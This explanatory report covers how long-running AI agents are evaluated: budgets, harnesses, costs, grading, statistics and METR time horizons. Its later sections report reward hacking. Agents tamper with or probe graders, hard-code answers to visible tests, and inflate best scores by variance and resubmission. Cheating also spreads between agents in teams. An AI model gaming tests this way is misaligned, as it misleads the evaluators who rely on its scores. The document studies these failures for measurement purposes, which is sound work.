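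Larger budgets don't help on every benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks that don't test hacking. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the budgets that published tests normally use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
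|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two programming benchmarks in the first two rows by about 25%. The gains in those rows are small because published tests already allow enough tokens to capture most of that improvement. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems and varied a lot between models.

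McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when an agent can use them to search, revise or check its work. The rules for submitting answers also affect scores. Their agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 9.3 points when the agent got no feedback and 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right. Some of the larger gain probably came from ruling out wrong answers one at a time, which a real client might not tolerate.

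### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them on one run or on ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two, counting a group of ten runs as a success if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
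| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Ten runs have an advantage over one even if the agent does nothing clever with them. If each has a 10% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice, this helps only if someone can tell which of the ten results is right.

The advantage was much smaller on the first three benchmarks, where the agent works in an environment that keeps its changes. On these, splitting the tokens helped only close to the largest total budget, because each short run needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also benefited less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run.

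### Why people overtook agents in RE-Bench

RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR released in 2024, compared agents with human experts at several time limits. The result depended on the limit, with agents ahead when both had two hours and the experts ahead when both had longer.

In its work on the "expenditure horizon", METR (2026) suggests that this crossover happens because agents can find only some kinds of improvement. Suppose a program has many possible improvements, each worth 1% in speed. An agent can find eight of them for $100 each and will never find the rest. A person can find any of them, but each costs $500 in working time. With $800, the agent finds all eight while the person finds one. With $4,000 they are level, and after that the person leads. Running the agent again doesn't help, because it finds the same eight.

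The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two are equal, $4,000 in this example. METR tried to measure it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Accounts from two frequent contributors implied that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran agents six times, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026.

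The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their final programs again, because training times vary by chance and the agents had kept the versions that happened to run fast. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR's estimates of the expenditure horizon ranged from zero to $3,000. These amounts are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that METR estimates has gone into the contest, according to The Decoder.

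So people still overtook these agents, at least on a program that experts had already improved many times. The point where they did so is uncertain because the estimate of human cost is based largely on two interviews. The Decoder notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which were already out, and several stronger models have followed.

### EdgeBench

RE-Bench gave agents hours to work on each task. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, gave them at least half a day on each of 134 tasks to measure how they improve while working. On the tasks for which the team recorded human effort, experts spent an average of 57 hours and up to 320.

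| Family | Tasks | Example | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Predicting when batteries will fail | 48.5 | 44.3 |
| Software engineering | 36 | Rewriting the program Git in another language | 67.4 | 65.0 |
| Optimisation | 19 | Planning routes for vehicles | 36.5 | 33.6 |
| Professional work | 19 | Auditing insurance claims for fraud | 47.0 | 45.7 |
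| Formal mathematics | 13 | Writing a computer-checked proof | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| Games | 8 | Playing the dungeon game *NetHack* | 39.3 | 39.1 |

The scores are averages out of 100 after 12 hours, with three runs per task. Outsiders can check only some of them, because ByteDance Seed has not released every task. According to its project page, *EdgeBench* (2026), the 51 released tasks include all eight games but only four of the 39 tasks in science and machine learning.

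An agent can run its own tests in its workspace any number of times. It can also submit its work to a separate computer that holds the hidden tests and returns a score, a list of failed tests or written comments, depending on the task. The harness limits how often the agent can submit. It also scores the work at regular intervals without notifying the agent, so that the researchers can follow progress between submissions.

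Within a single run, the score rises in jumps. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the first detection of gravitational waves (ripples in space) from the raw data that two detectors recorded in 2015. It submitted 224 times in 12 hours, but only 27 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The biggest jump, from 52.3 to 59.7, came after the agent saw its scores for separate parts of the work and concentrated on the motion of the two colliding black holes, the part with the most weight.

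Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far follows a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the score the curve levels off at, t_mid is the time to reach half of S_max, and β (beta) sets how sharply the curve rises. With an S_max of 60, a t_mid of one hour and a β of 1, an agent scores 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 55 after twelve. Claude Opus 4.8's actual average was 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining scores to within about a point, which could save evaluators money.

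Zhu, Zhou and colleagues derive the curve from a simple model. If x is the share of the attainable score that an agent has reached, then

dx / d(log t) = β x (1 − x)

Because of the logarithm, progress depends on how many times the elapsed time has doubled. The factor x reflects the way finished parts help with others. For example, a working program makes the next bug easier to find. The factor 1 − x is the work that remains.

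### Learning or more attempts?

*EdgeBench* interprets the rising scores as learning from the environment. But the best score so far can never fall, and an agent that tries things at random will also raise it. An agent raised its best score this way during development of the *NetHack* task. It deliberately made the results more variable, then made 311 submissions with an average score of 484 and a best of 1,501.

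The shape of the curve can't settle the question, because a curve that describes repeated independent attempts fits the averages almost as well as the formula does. Its typical error is 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the formula.

In an experiment on 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each task either for 12 hours without a break or in six separate two-hour runs, each starting from scratch, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best of the short runs averaged 36.1. This gap suggests that the agent did more in the continuous runs than make a series of independent attempts.

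But a restart takes away both what the agent has learned and its unfinished work. An agent can't finish a program in two hours if writing it takes five, however much the agent has learned. A better test would add a third group that kept its files but lost its notes and feedback every two hours. The difference between that group and the continuous runs would show how much the knowledge helped.

Separating learning from prior knowledge is even harder. To do this, the team chose 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.9 on average, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and a trend fitted to the leading models doubles roughly every three months. But models with similar first attempts can still differ in prior knowledge, and one that knows more methods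 can choose a better second approach after the first fails. GPT-5.5 had no internet access in the gravitational-wave task, but its training data may have included that famous analysis. The results show that agents make good use of a long run, but not that the improvement comes only from what they learn during it.

### What the harness does during a long run

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and the history of a long run soon exceeds it. The harness has to decide what the model will still see. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, describe a harness for everyday jobs such as researching a subject and turning it into a report. It manages a run as follows:

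1. It divides the request into at most six smaller jobs.
2. It carries out the model's tool calls, such as web searches, and shortens long results before the model reads them.
3. When the history reaches 90% of its allowed length, the model writes a summary of the older steps. The original request and the latest actions stay as they were.
4. After each job, it passes on the answer and the files but leaves out the detailed record.
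5. At the end, the model compares the result with the original request and repairs what is missing.

Zheng and colleagues switched parts of this harness off and ran the same model, GLM-5.2, on 104 tasks.

| Divides the request | Checks and repairs the result | Score (0 to 1) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.771 | 27.6 |
| Yes | No | 0.804 | 38.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.804 | 29.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.821 | 53.6 |

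The final check alone gave about two-thirds of the improvement and added two minutes. Using both features almost doubled the time, so a comparison at equal time might favour the simpler version. Zheng and colleagues left the summaries on throughout, because without them the agent ran out of context space or lost track of its work.

*EdgeBench* tested two additions to its standard harness on 14 tasks. In *goal mode*, the agent writes down a goal at the start and marks it complete only after checking the result. In the *Ralph loop*, the harness starts a fresh session at least every two hours, and the new session reads a progress file that the previous one left. GPT-5.5 averaged 42.6 with the standard harness, 43.1 with goal mode and 43.4 with the Ralph loop. GPT-5.4 averaged 26.1, 31.8 and 27.6, respectively. The Ralph loop's effect varied by task. It raised GPT-5.5's score for tracing groundwater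 pollution to its source from 38.5 to 62.2, but lowered its score on a software design task from 62.5 to 41.7. With at most three runs per task, chance may explain much of this variation.

These effects are small compared with the gain on ARC-AGI-3 from keeping a model's earlier reasoning. One likely reason is that agents in *EdgeBench* could already keep their notes and results in files.

Even with those files, a larger context window helped. On 42 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points more with a window of 1 million tokens than with 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points more after twelve hours. The order in the main ranking might have been different with equal windows, because Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by only 2.9 points and ran mostly with the large window, while the other models had 200,000 to 256,000 tokens.

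A harness for long runs also has to handle interruptions. *EdgeBench*'s harness restarts the agent after a crash or a failed connection and stops it from giving up early. GPT-5.4 lost its connection much more often than GPT-5.5, especially after the first six hours. *EdgeBench* counts these disconnections as part of the test because real users would have the same trouble. This is reasonable for choosing a product, but a safety evaluator measuring what a model can do should repeat the interrupted runs.

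### What a set of runs costs

The basic calculation is

cost = tasks × repeats × tokens per run × price per token

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, the evaluator runs each five times, and a run uses 20 million tokens. Assume an average price of $1 per million tokens. Real prices vary between models, and writing usually costs more than reading. The cost is then

50 × 5 × 20 × $1 = $5,000

The tokens would cost $625 at 2.5 million per run, and up to $12,500 at 50 million. For some tasks, experiments cost more than tokens. They made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs. If they made up 80% in the example, the total would be $25,000. The 250 runs of 12 hours each would take 3,000 hours, or five days with 25 agents working at once.

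Google publishes measured costs for a benchmark of 30 Android programming tasks, each run five times. The table gives some November results from Google's *Leaderboard Archive* (2026). Cost and hours are for one attempt at all 30 tasks, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Model and harness | Pass rate | Hours | Cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | 40.0% | 70.7 | $1,575 | $131 |
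| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 37.3% | 56.6 | $1,150 | $103 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 29.3% | 26.6 | $100 | $11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 28.0% | 7.9 | $376 | $45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode | 17.3% | 12.0 | $10 | $2 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost almost 16 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. Its higher pass rate could partly be luck, because its margin of error (24% to 56%) overlaps widely with that of GPT-6.1 Sol (15% to 43%). The harness and the reasoning setting also differ between rows, so the table compares complete products rather than models.

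Cost per success can help an evaluator choose a budget. If a model solves a hard task in 5% of runs at $5 each, 40% at $20 and 50% at $50, a success costs an average of $100, $50 and $100 respectively. AISI found that cost per success also fell and then rose with budget on difficult hacking challenges. Very small budgets produce almost no successes, and very large ones mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

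The token budget with the lowest cost per success suits someone who wants to use a model economically. A safety evaluator should raise the budget until more tokens no longer let the model solve new tasks, because a determined attacker may be willing to pay $100. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the evaluator can afford, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

### What to report with a score

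Benchmark reports need to cover changes to the benchmark as well as its settings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced new tasks and new evaluation software together. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error, but the scores alone can't show which change caused a difference. For one of its game benchmarks, Epoch AI reports when the harness condenses the history and which older models it ran again after changing a rule. It also reports that the main score is the better of two games, which tends to be higher than an average.

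A reader needs at least the following to interpret a score on a long task:

- the exact model, its reasoning setting and the date of the runs
- the harness and its version, the tools, the internet access, the size of the context window and how the harness summarises or stores old text
- the limits on tokens, time and steps, and whether the agent knew them
- the number of runs per task, and whether the score is an average, the best result or the chance that any run succeeds
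- how many answers the agent could submit, and what feedback it got
- the total cost, including experiments
- how many runs hit a limit or broke down for technical reasons. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, about a third of the Terminal-Bench runs without feedback used up all their tokens, compared with 6% on FrontierMath.

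## Grading long runs and detecting cheating

A grader scores a long run using the changed environment and the *transcript*, the record of everything the agent wrote, did and observed. The same runs can get very different scores depending on whether the grader checks for a finished product, gives partial credit for progress, or gives credit only to agents that succeed every time.

### Ways to grade a run

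*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, distinguishes graders that compare the agent's steps with a reference, check the outcome, or use a judge. Comparing steps works poorly for long runs because many valid sequences of steps lead to the same result. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who asks for a quiet hotel room. An agent may read the support ticket before or after it opens the booking, so a grader that required one order would fail valid runs.

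*Checking the final state* avoids this problem. In ThinkingBox, the quiet-room task starts with an empty list of special requests and an open ticket. The agent passes only if the request is on the booking and the ticket is closed with the right resolution. An agent fails if it tells the customer it has added the request but hasn't. The grader compares the whole database with the expected one, so it also catches an unwanted change to another customer's booking. The method takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but the designers must be able to specify every acceptable final state. It also misses misconduct that leaves no trace in the records, such as reading a private file.

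*Hidden tests* are the usual way to grade software, because two good programs may share almost no code. The grader runs the program on inputs that the agent hasn't seen. In most *SWE-Marathon* tasks, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) give agents some visible tests and score them with stricter hidden ones. They argue that without visible tests, the instructions might have to be unrealistically detailed. A hidden test can fail good work if it checks something the instructions don't require. Tests can also be harsh when one failed test fails the whole task. One agent building a C compiler scored zero after it stopped with 778 of 780 visible tests passed.

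*Partial credit* gives marks for intermediate results, so a nearly finished program scores more than no program at all. The marks depend on how the designers divide and weight the task, though, so a model that earns 80% of the marks may not have done 80% of the work. Even work that is 80% complete may be unusable.

*Rubrics applied by people* are lists of criteria that experts use to judge the work. Experts can recognise a good solution that nobody expected, and Kirgis and colleagues relied on experts because no program can check whether a research idea is worthwhile. But experts disagree, and they may be biased if they know an AI did the work. Grading is also slow. At an hour each, the 1,300 runs in *SWE-Marathon* would take one full-time grader more than seven months.

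*Rubrics applied by a model* are much cheaper. In *SWE-Marathon*, an agent opens the finished copy of a web product in a browser and tries to use it, and a separate judge scores the evidence. One copy of the chat program Slack passed all its other tests, but users couldn't get past the registration window. If a task requires both tests and a browser rubric, the run gets the lower of the two scores.

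Model judges make mistakes, and they may be wrong more often when they report a problem than when they report none. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the paper on ThinkingBox, describes a check in which two model judges assessed whether simulated customers had kept to the facts they were given. Two people reviewed 120 of the judgments. They agreed with most of the findings of no problem, but confirmed far fewer of the reported problems. ThinkingBox therefore uses judges only for narrow questions, such as whether the agent told the customer that the quiet room wasn't guaranteed, and in only 30 of its 507 tasks. scBench-Long needs no judge for final answers because it uses a controlled list of terms.

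### Partial credit in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks in nine categories, including software engineering, scientific computing, games and reproducing experiments. The agent works through a command line, usually with a 90-minute limit. An average run took 239 steps and 89 minutes, used 9.8 million tokens and cost about $11. Each model attempted each task once.

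Many of the tasks are broken projects that the agent has to repair. When the run ends, a program scores each of several subtasks from 0 to 1 and combines the results:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here r is a subtask's score, w is its weight and K is the number of subtasks. An agent that scores 1, 1, 0.8 and 0 on four equally weighted subtasks gets an R of 0.70. If the last subtask is the final goal and counts double, the same scores give an R of 0.56. In the repair tasks, the visible checks cover file formats and simple examples and carry little weight. Most of the credit comes from hidden cases with harder inputs, such as missing values or renamed fields.

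Grok 4.5 did best by every measure, but its results varied widely between them. Its average partial credit was 0.51. It passed 13 tasks (28.3%), which required a score of at least 0.95 on each, and got a perfect score on nine (19.6%). Across all 17 models, the pass rate was 6.4% and the rate of perfect scores was 3.2%. Ten models had no perfect scores.

Of the 782 runs, 50 passed and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 made some progress, and 90 of them scored at least 0.75. Pass-or-fail grading would give all 732 unsuccessful runs the same score. For example, neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 passed any tasks, but Kimi averaged 0.25 and came close to passing five, while Grok averaged 0.10.

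A threshold of 0.95 is stricter for some tasks than for others. An agent can fail one subtask and still pass if the task has 20 equally weighted subtasks, but not if it has ten. Pass rates are also low partly because Li, Li and colleagues repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the tasks and adjusted them until they were hard but still solvable. This may have put that model at a disadvantage.

The scores depend heavily on speed. In 79% of the unsuccessful runs that Li, Li and colleagues classified, the agent was still working when time ran out. In 14 others, the agent stopped early with a score of at least 0.75, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Seven models stopped early on the same legal task, with about 20 minutes left and scores between 0.80 and 0.87. The models may all have been overconfident, but the hidden checks may also require something that the instructions don't make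 clear. Finding out would require comparing the transcripts with the instructions.

### What 46 tasks can show

A model that passes 7 of 46 tasks has a pass rate of 15.2%, but it might have done better or worse on another 46 tasks of the same kind. The usual 95% confidence interval for a pass rate p on n tasks is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 5% to 26% for seven passes. For three passes the lower end is below zero, and for no passes the interval has no width, as if the model were certain never to pass. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

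[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For seven passes in 46, the Wilson interval runs from about 8% to 28%. The table gives the same calculation for every model in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench.

| Passes | Models | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Grok 4.5 | 28.3% | 17% to 43% |
| 7 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 | 15.2% | 8% to 28% |
| 3 | MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.5% | 2% to 18% |
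| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.7 Max, GLM 5.1, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.3% | 1% to 15% |
| 1 | GLM 5.2, Qwen3.6 Plus, GPT-5.4, Hy3 | 2.2% | 0.4% to 11% |
| 0 | Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

All the models tried the same tasks, so a test of whether one model is better than another can use only the tasks that exactly one of the two passed. If the models are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being the one that passed any such task. This test is better than checking whether the models' intervals overlap, because they can overlap even when one model is better.

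GPT-5.6 Sol passed seven tasks and Grok 4.5 passed thirteen. If Grok 4.5 passed all seven of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, the two models differed on six tasks, and Grok 4.5 won them all. If each of those six were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 3% of the time. But if GPT-5.6 Sol passed just one task that Grok 4.5 failed, the split is seven to one, and the chance rises to 7%. So by the common 5% standard, the pass counts alone don't establish that Grok 4.5 is better.

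Grok 4.5's lead over the models with three or fewer passes does meet the 5% standard. Even if Grok 4.5 and a model with three passes had passed none of the same tasks, a 13 to 3 split would happen by chance only 2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 also meet the standard against the two models with no passes, but their lead over models with two or three passes could be luck, as could all the differences further down the table. The 2% result is not conclusive either, because seventeen models make 136 pairs, and a few of these would probably reach the 5% standard by chance. The benchmark's results don't include any models from the Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families, so these comparisons don't cover the newest models.

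### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Running each task several times shows how reliable an agent is. If an agent has a chance p of completing a task and its attempts are independent, then over k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success every time = pᵏ

Researchers write these measures as pass@k and pass^k. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of single attempts at the same ten tasks. Agent A always completes six tasks and never completes the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of completing each task. The table shows their expected results over five attempts per task.

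| Agent | Average for one attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Agent B is more useful to someone who can check each result and try again, such as a mathematician with a proof checker. Agent A is better for work such as paying refunds, where a mistake costs money and may go unnoticed.

ThinkingBox measures this on 507 tasks from five business settings: retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and staff support at a consulting firm. Each model tries each task 20 times, starting from a fresh copy of the records each time. The table combines results from Li, Ko and colleagues with results from Microsoft.

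| Model | Average for one run | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about equally good on a single run, but Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time, while GPT-5.4 did so on 128. Claude Opus 5 is therefore more like agent A. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never pass any task 20 times in a row. Qwen3.8-27B is more like agent B. It passed 89% of the tasks at least once, almost as many as GPT-5.4 (91%).

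Repeating tasks doesn't reduce sampling error as much as adding new ones. If Claude Opus 5's 10,140 runs were all independent, the standard error of its average would be about 0.5 percentage points. Li, Ko and colleagues report a standard error of 1.9 points, which is larger because 20 runs of one task tend to have similar results.

On average, about 80% of failed runs involved a tool error or an unsuccessful search from which the agent didn't recover. In another 10%, the agent made an incorrect change. Some runs fail because the test equipment breaks. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* says that ThinkingBox reports these failures separately and doesn't count them against the agent.

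Twenty runs per task are expensive when each takes many hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark with 34 tasks of up to 20 hours each. The benchmark runs each task five times and publishes the average, best and worst scores. Even an agent with an 80% chance of completing a task, the level AISI used for its time horizons, would succeed 20 times in a row only about 1% of the time.

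### Cheating as a measurement error

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. An agent might tamper with the tests, store the expected answers, or pass off an existing program as its own work. This causes measurement error whatever the agent's reasons. The score is too high if the cheat works, and it may be too low if the grader catches the cheat and gives zero, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly.

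*SWE-Marathon* was designed with this problem in mind. It has 20 software tasks that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Eight require a new version of an existing library or tool, five require a working copy of a commercial or social web product, five involve machine learning, and two involve optimisation. Before release, other agents searched the tasks for ways to cheat, and the designers fixed 12 that the agents found.

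Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five runs per task and time limits of two to ten hours. None succeeded in more than 30% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had the top score at release, 26%, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*. The 95% interval for that score is 18% to 35% if all 100 runs are independent, but about 12% to 48% if the five runs of each task always had the same result.

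Desai and colleagues used a model judge to help examine the transcripts and submitted work from all 1,300 runs. The judge gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more meant the agent had at least started to cheat, for example by probing the grader. A score of 0.85 or more meant it had submitted work containing a deliberate cheat. By this measure, agents attempted to cheat in 13.8% of runs and submitted a cheat in 10.2%. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 submitted cheats that the audit identified, so none of them passed.

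GPT-5.5 submitted a cheat in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in 1% or less. GPT-5.5's success rate would have been 26 percentage points higher if the grader had accepted all of its cheats, an increase as large as the best model's score. Cheating attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task.

The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the audit can only find cheating that leaves traces. For example, an agent could have tailored its program to the visible tests without mentioning this in the transcript.

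### How transcripts and held-back tests change scores

Reading the transcripts can lead graders to raise or lower a score. Suppose an agent passes 12 of 50 runs, for a score of 24%. The transcripts show that it cheated in three of the passes and that five of the failures were caused by crashes before it could act. Counting the cheats as failures and leaving out the crashes gives 9 passes in 45 runs, or 20%. If the three passes had been legitimate, the corrected score would have been 12 in 45, or 27%. Such crashes can be common. Desai and colleagues examined 746 failed runs and found that 141 had broken down before the agent took a step.

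Evaluators can also use transcripts to identify failures that are weak evidence about ability. Desai and colleagues classified 42 failures by GPT-5.5 with one harness, Terminus 2, and found that it had cheated in 24. Those 24 runs don't show whether the agent could have done the work without cheating. To find out, an evaluator can close the shortcut and rerun the tasks.

Held-back tests don't require anyone to interpret a transcript. In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, agents build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure of reward hacking is

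gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the percentage of visible tests an agent passes and the percentage of hidden tests it passes. Claude Code's average gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on how it searched for solutions. An agent with a 45-point gap might pass 98% of the visible tests and 53% of the hidden ones. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, so those tests hardly distinguished them. The largest gaps grew with program size. The gap that one run in ten exceeded rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

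Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. One "compiler" consisted of 2,900 lines that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, which is clearly cheating. But an honest programmer can also produce a gap by writing features that work on their own and fail when combined. The gap is a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but someone still has to read the code or the transcript to tell whether the cause is cheating or a bug.

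### How cheating spreads between agents

Most benchmarks test agents separately, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads. The agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests, one of which wrongly rejected correct code. An agent could pass that test only by writing special code that the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

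When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier work, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence telling the teams that any code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it. A seemingly harmless sentence in a harness could therefore change a benchmark's cheating rate considerably.

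After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the team's record, nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. Three rounds after agents in networks of 256 first saw the cheat, 30% were cheating, compared with 12% where honest agents had posted warnings. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

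Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. After seeing an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Faulty tests can reverse the ranking on a leaderboard that counts only passed tests. On such a leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored zero on these problems, far behind GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 96% of cases after seeing one accepted cheat.

The rates probably overstate how often agents cheat on well-made tasks, because cheating was the only way to pass in these experiments. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of them and used only programming problems. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting every benchmark run with a fresh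 agent and no access to other agents' work therefore removes most of this effect, but the resulting score may not predict how the same model behaves in a team.

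## Expressing results in hours of human work

Pass rates from different benchmarks are difficult to compare because they depend on how hard each benchmark's tasks are. METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, puts models on a common scale, the time skilled people need for the same work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

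### How METR calculates a time horizon

The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people try each task against the clock, and their times give the task's length.
2. An agent tries each task several times, and each run counts as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% horizon. The time at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

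To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than the ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. Each task typically gets about four human attempts (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

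The current set has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and the five research tasks of RE-Bench. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours, which is why the curve uses the logarithm of time. METR runs the agent six times on each task, with limits on tokens and time. People review any runs that look like reward hacking before the results count. A full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

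The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n, so sixteen similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

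Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any level of success:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

### A worked example

METR originally published a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the fitting, a penalty term that had made every curve slightly too shallow. In a post that month on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the corrected 50% horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes, and its other figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Rounding the first to 12 hours, or 720 minutes, gives the slope:

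β = ln 4 / ln(720/70) ≈ 0.595

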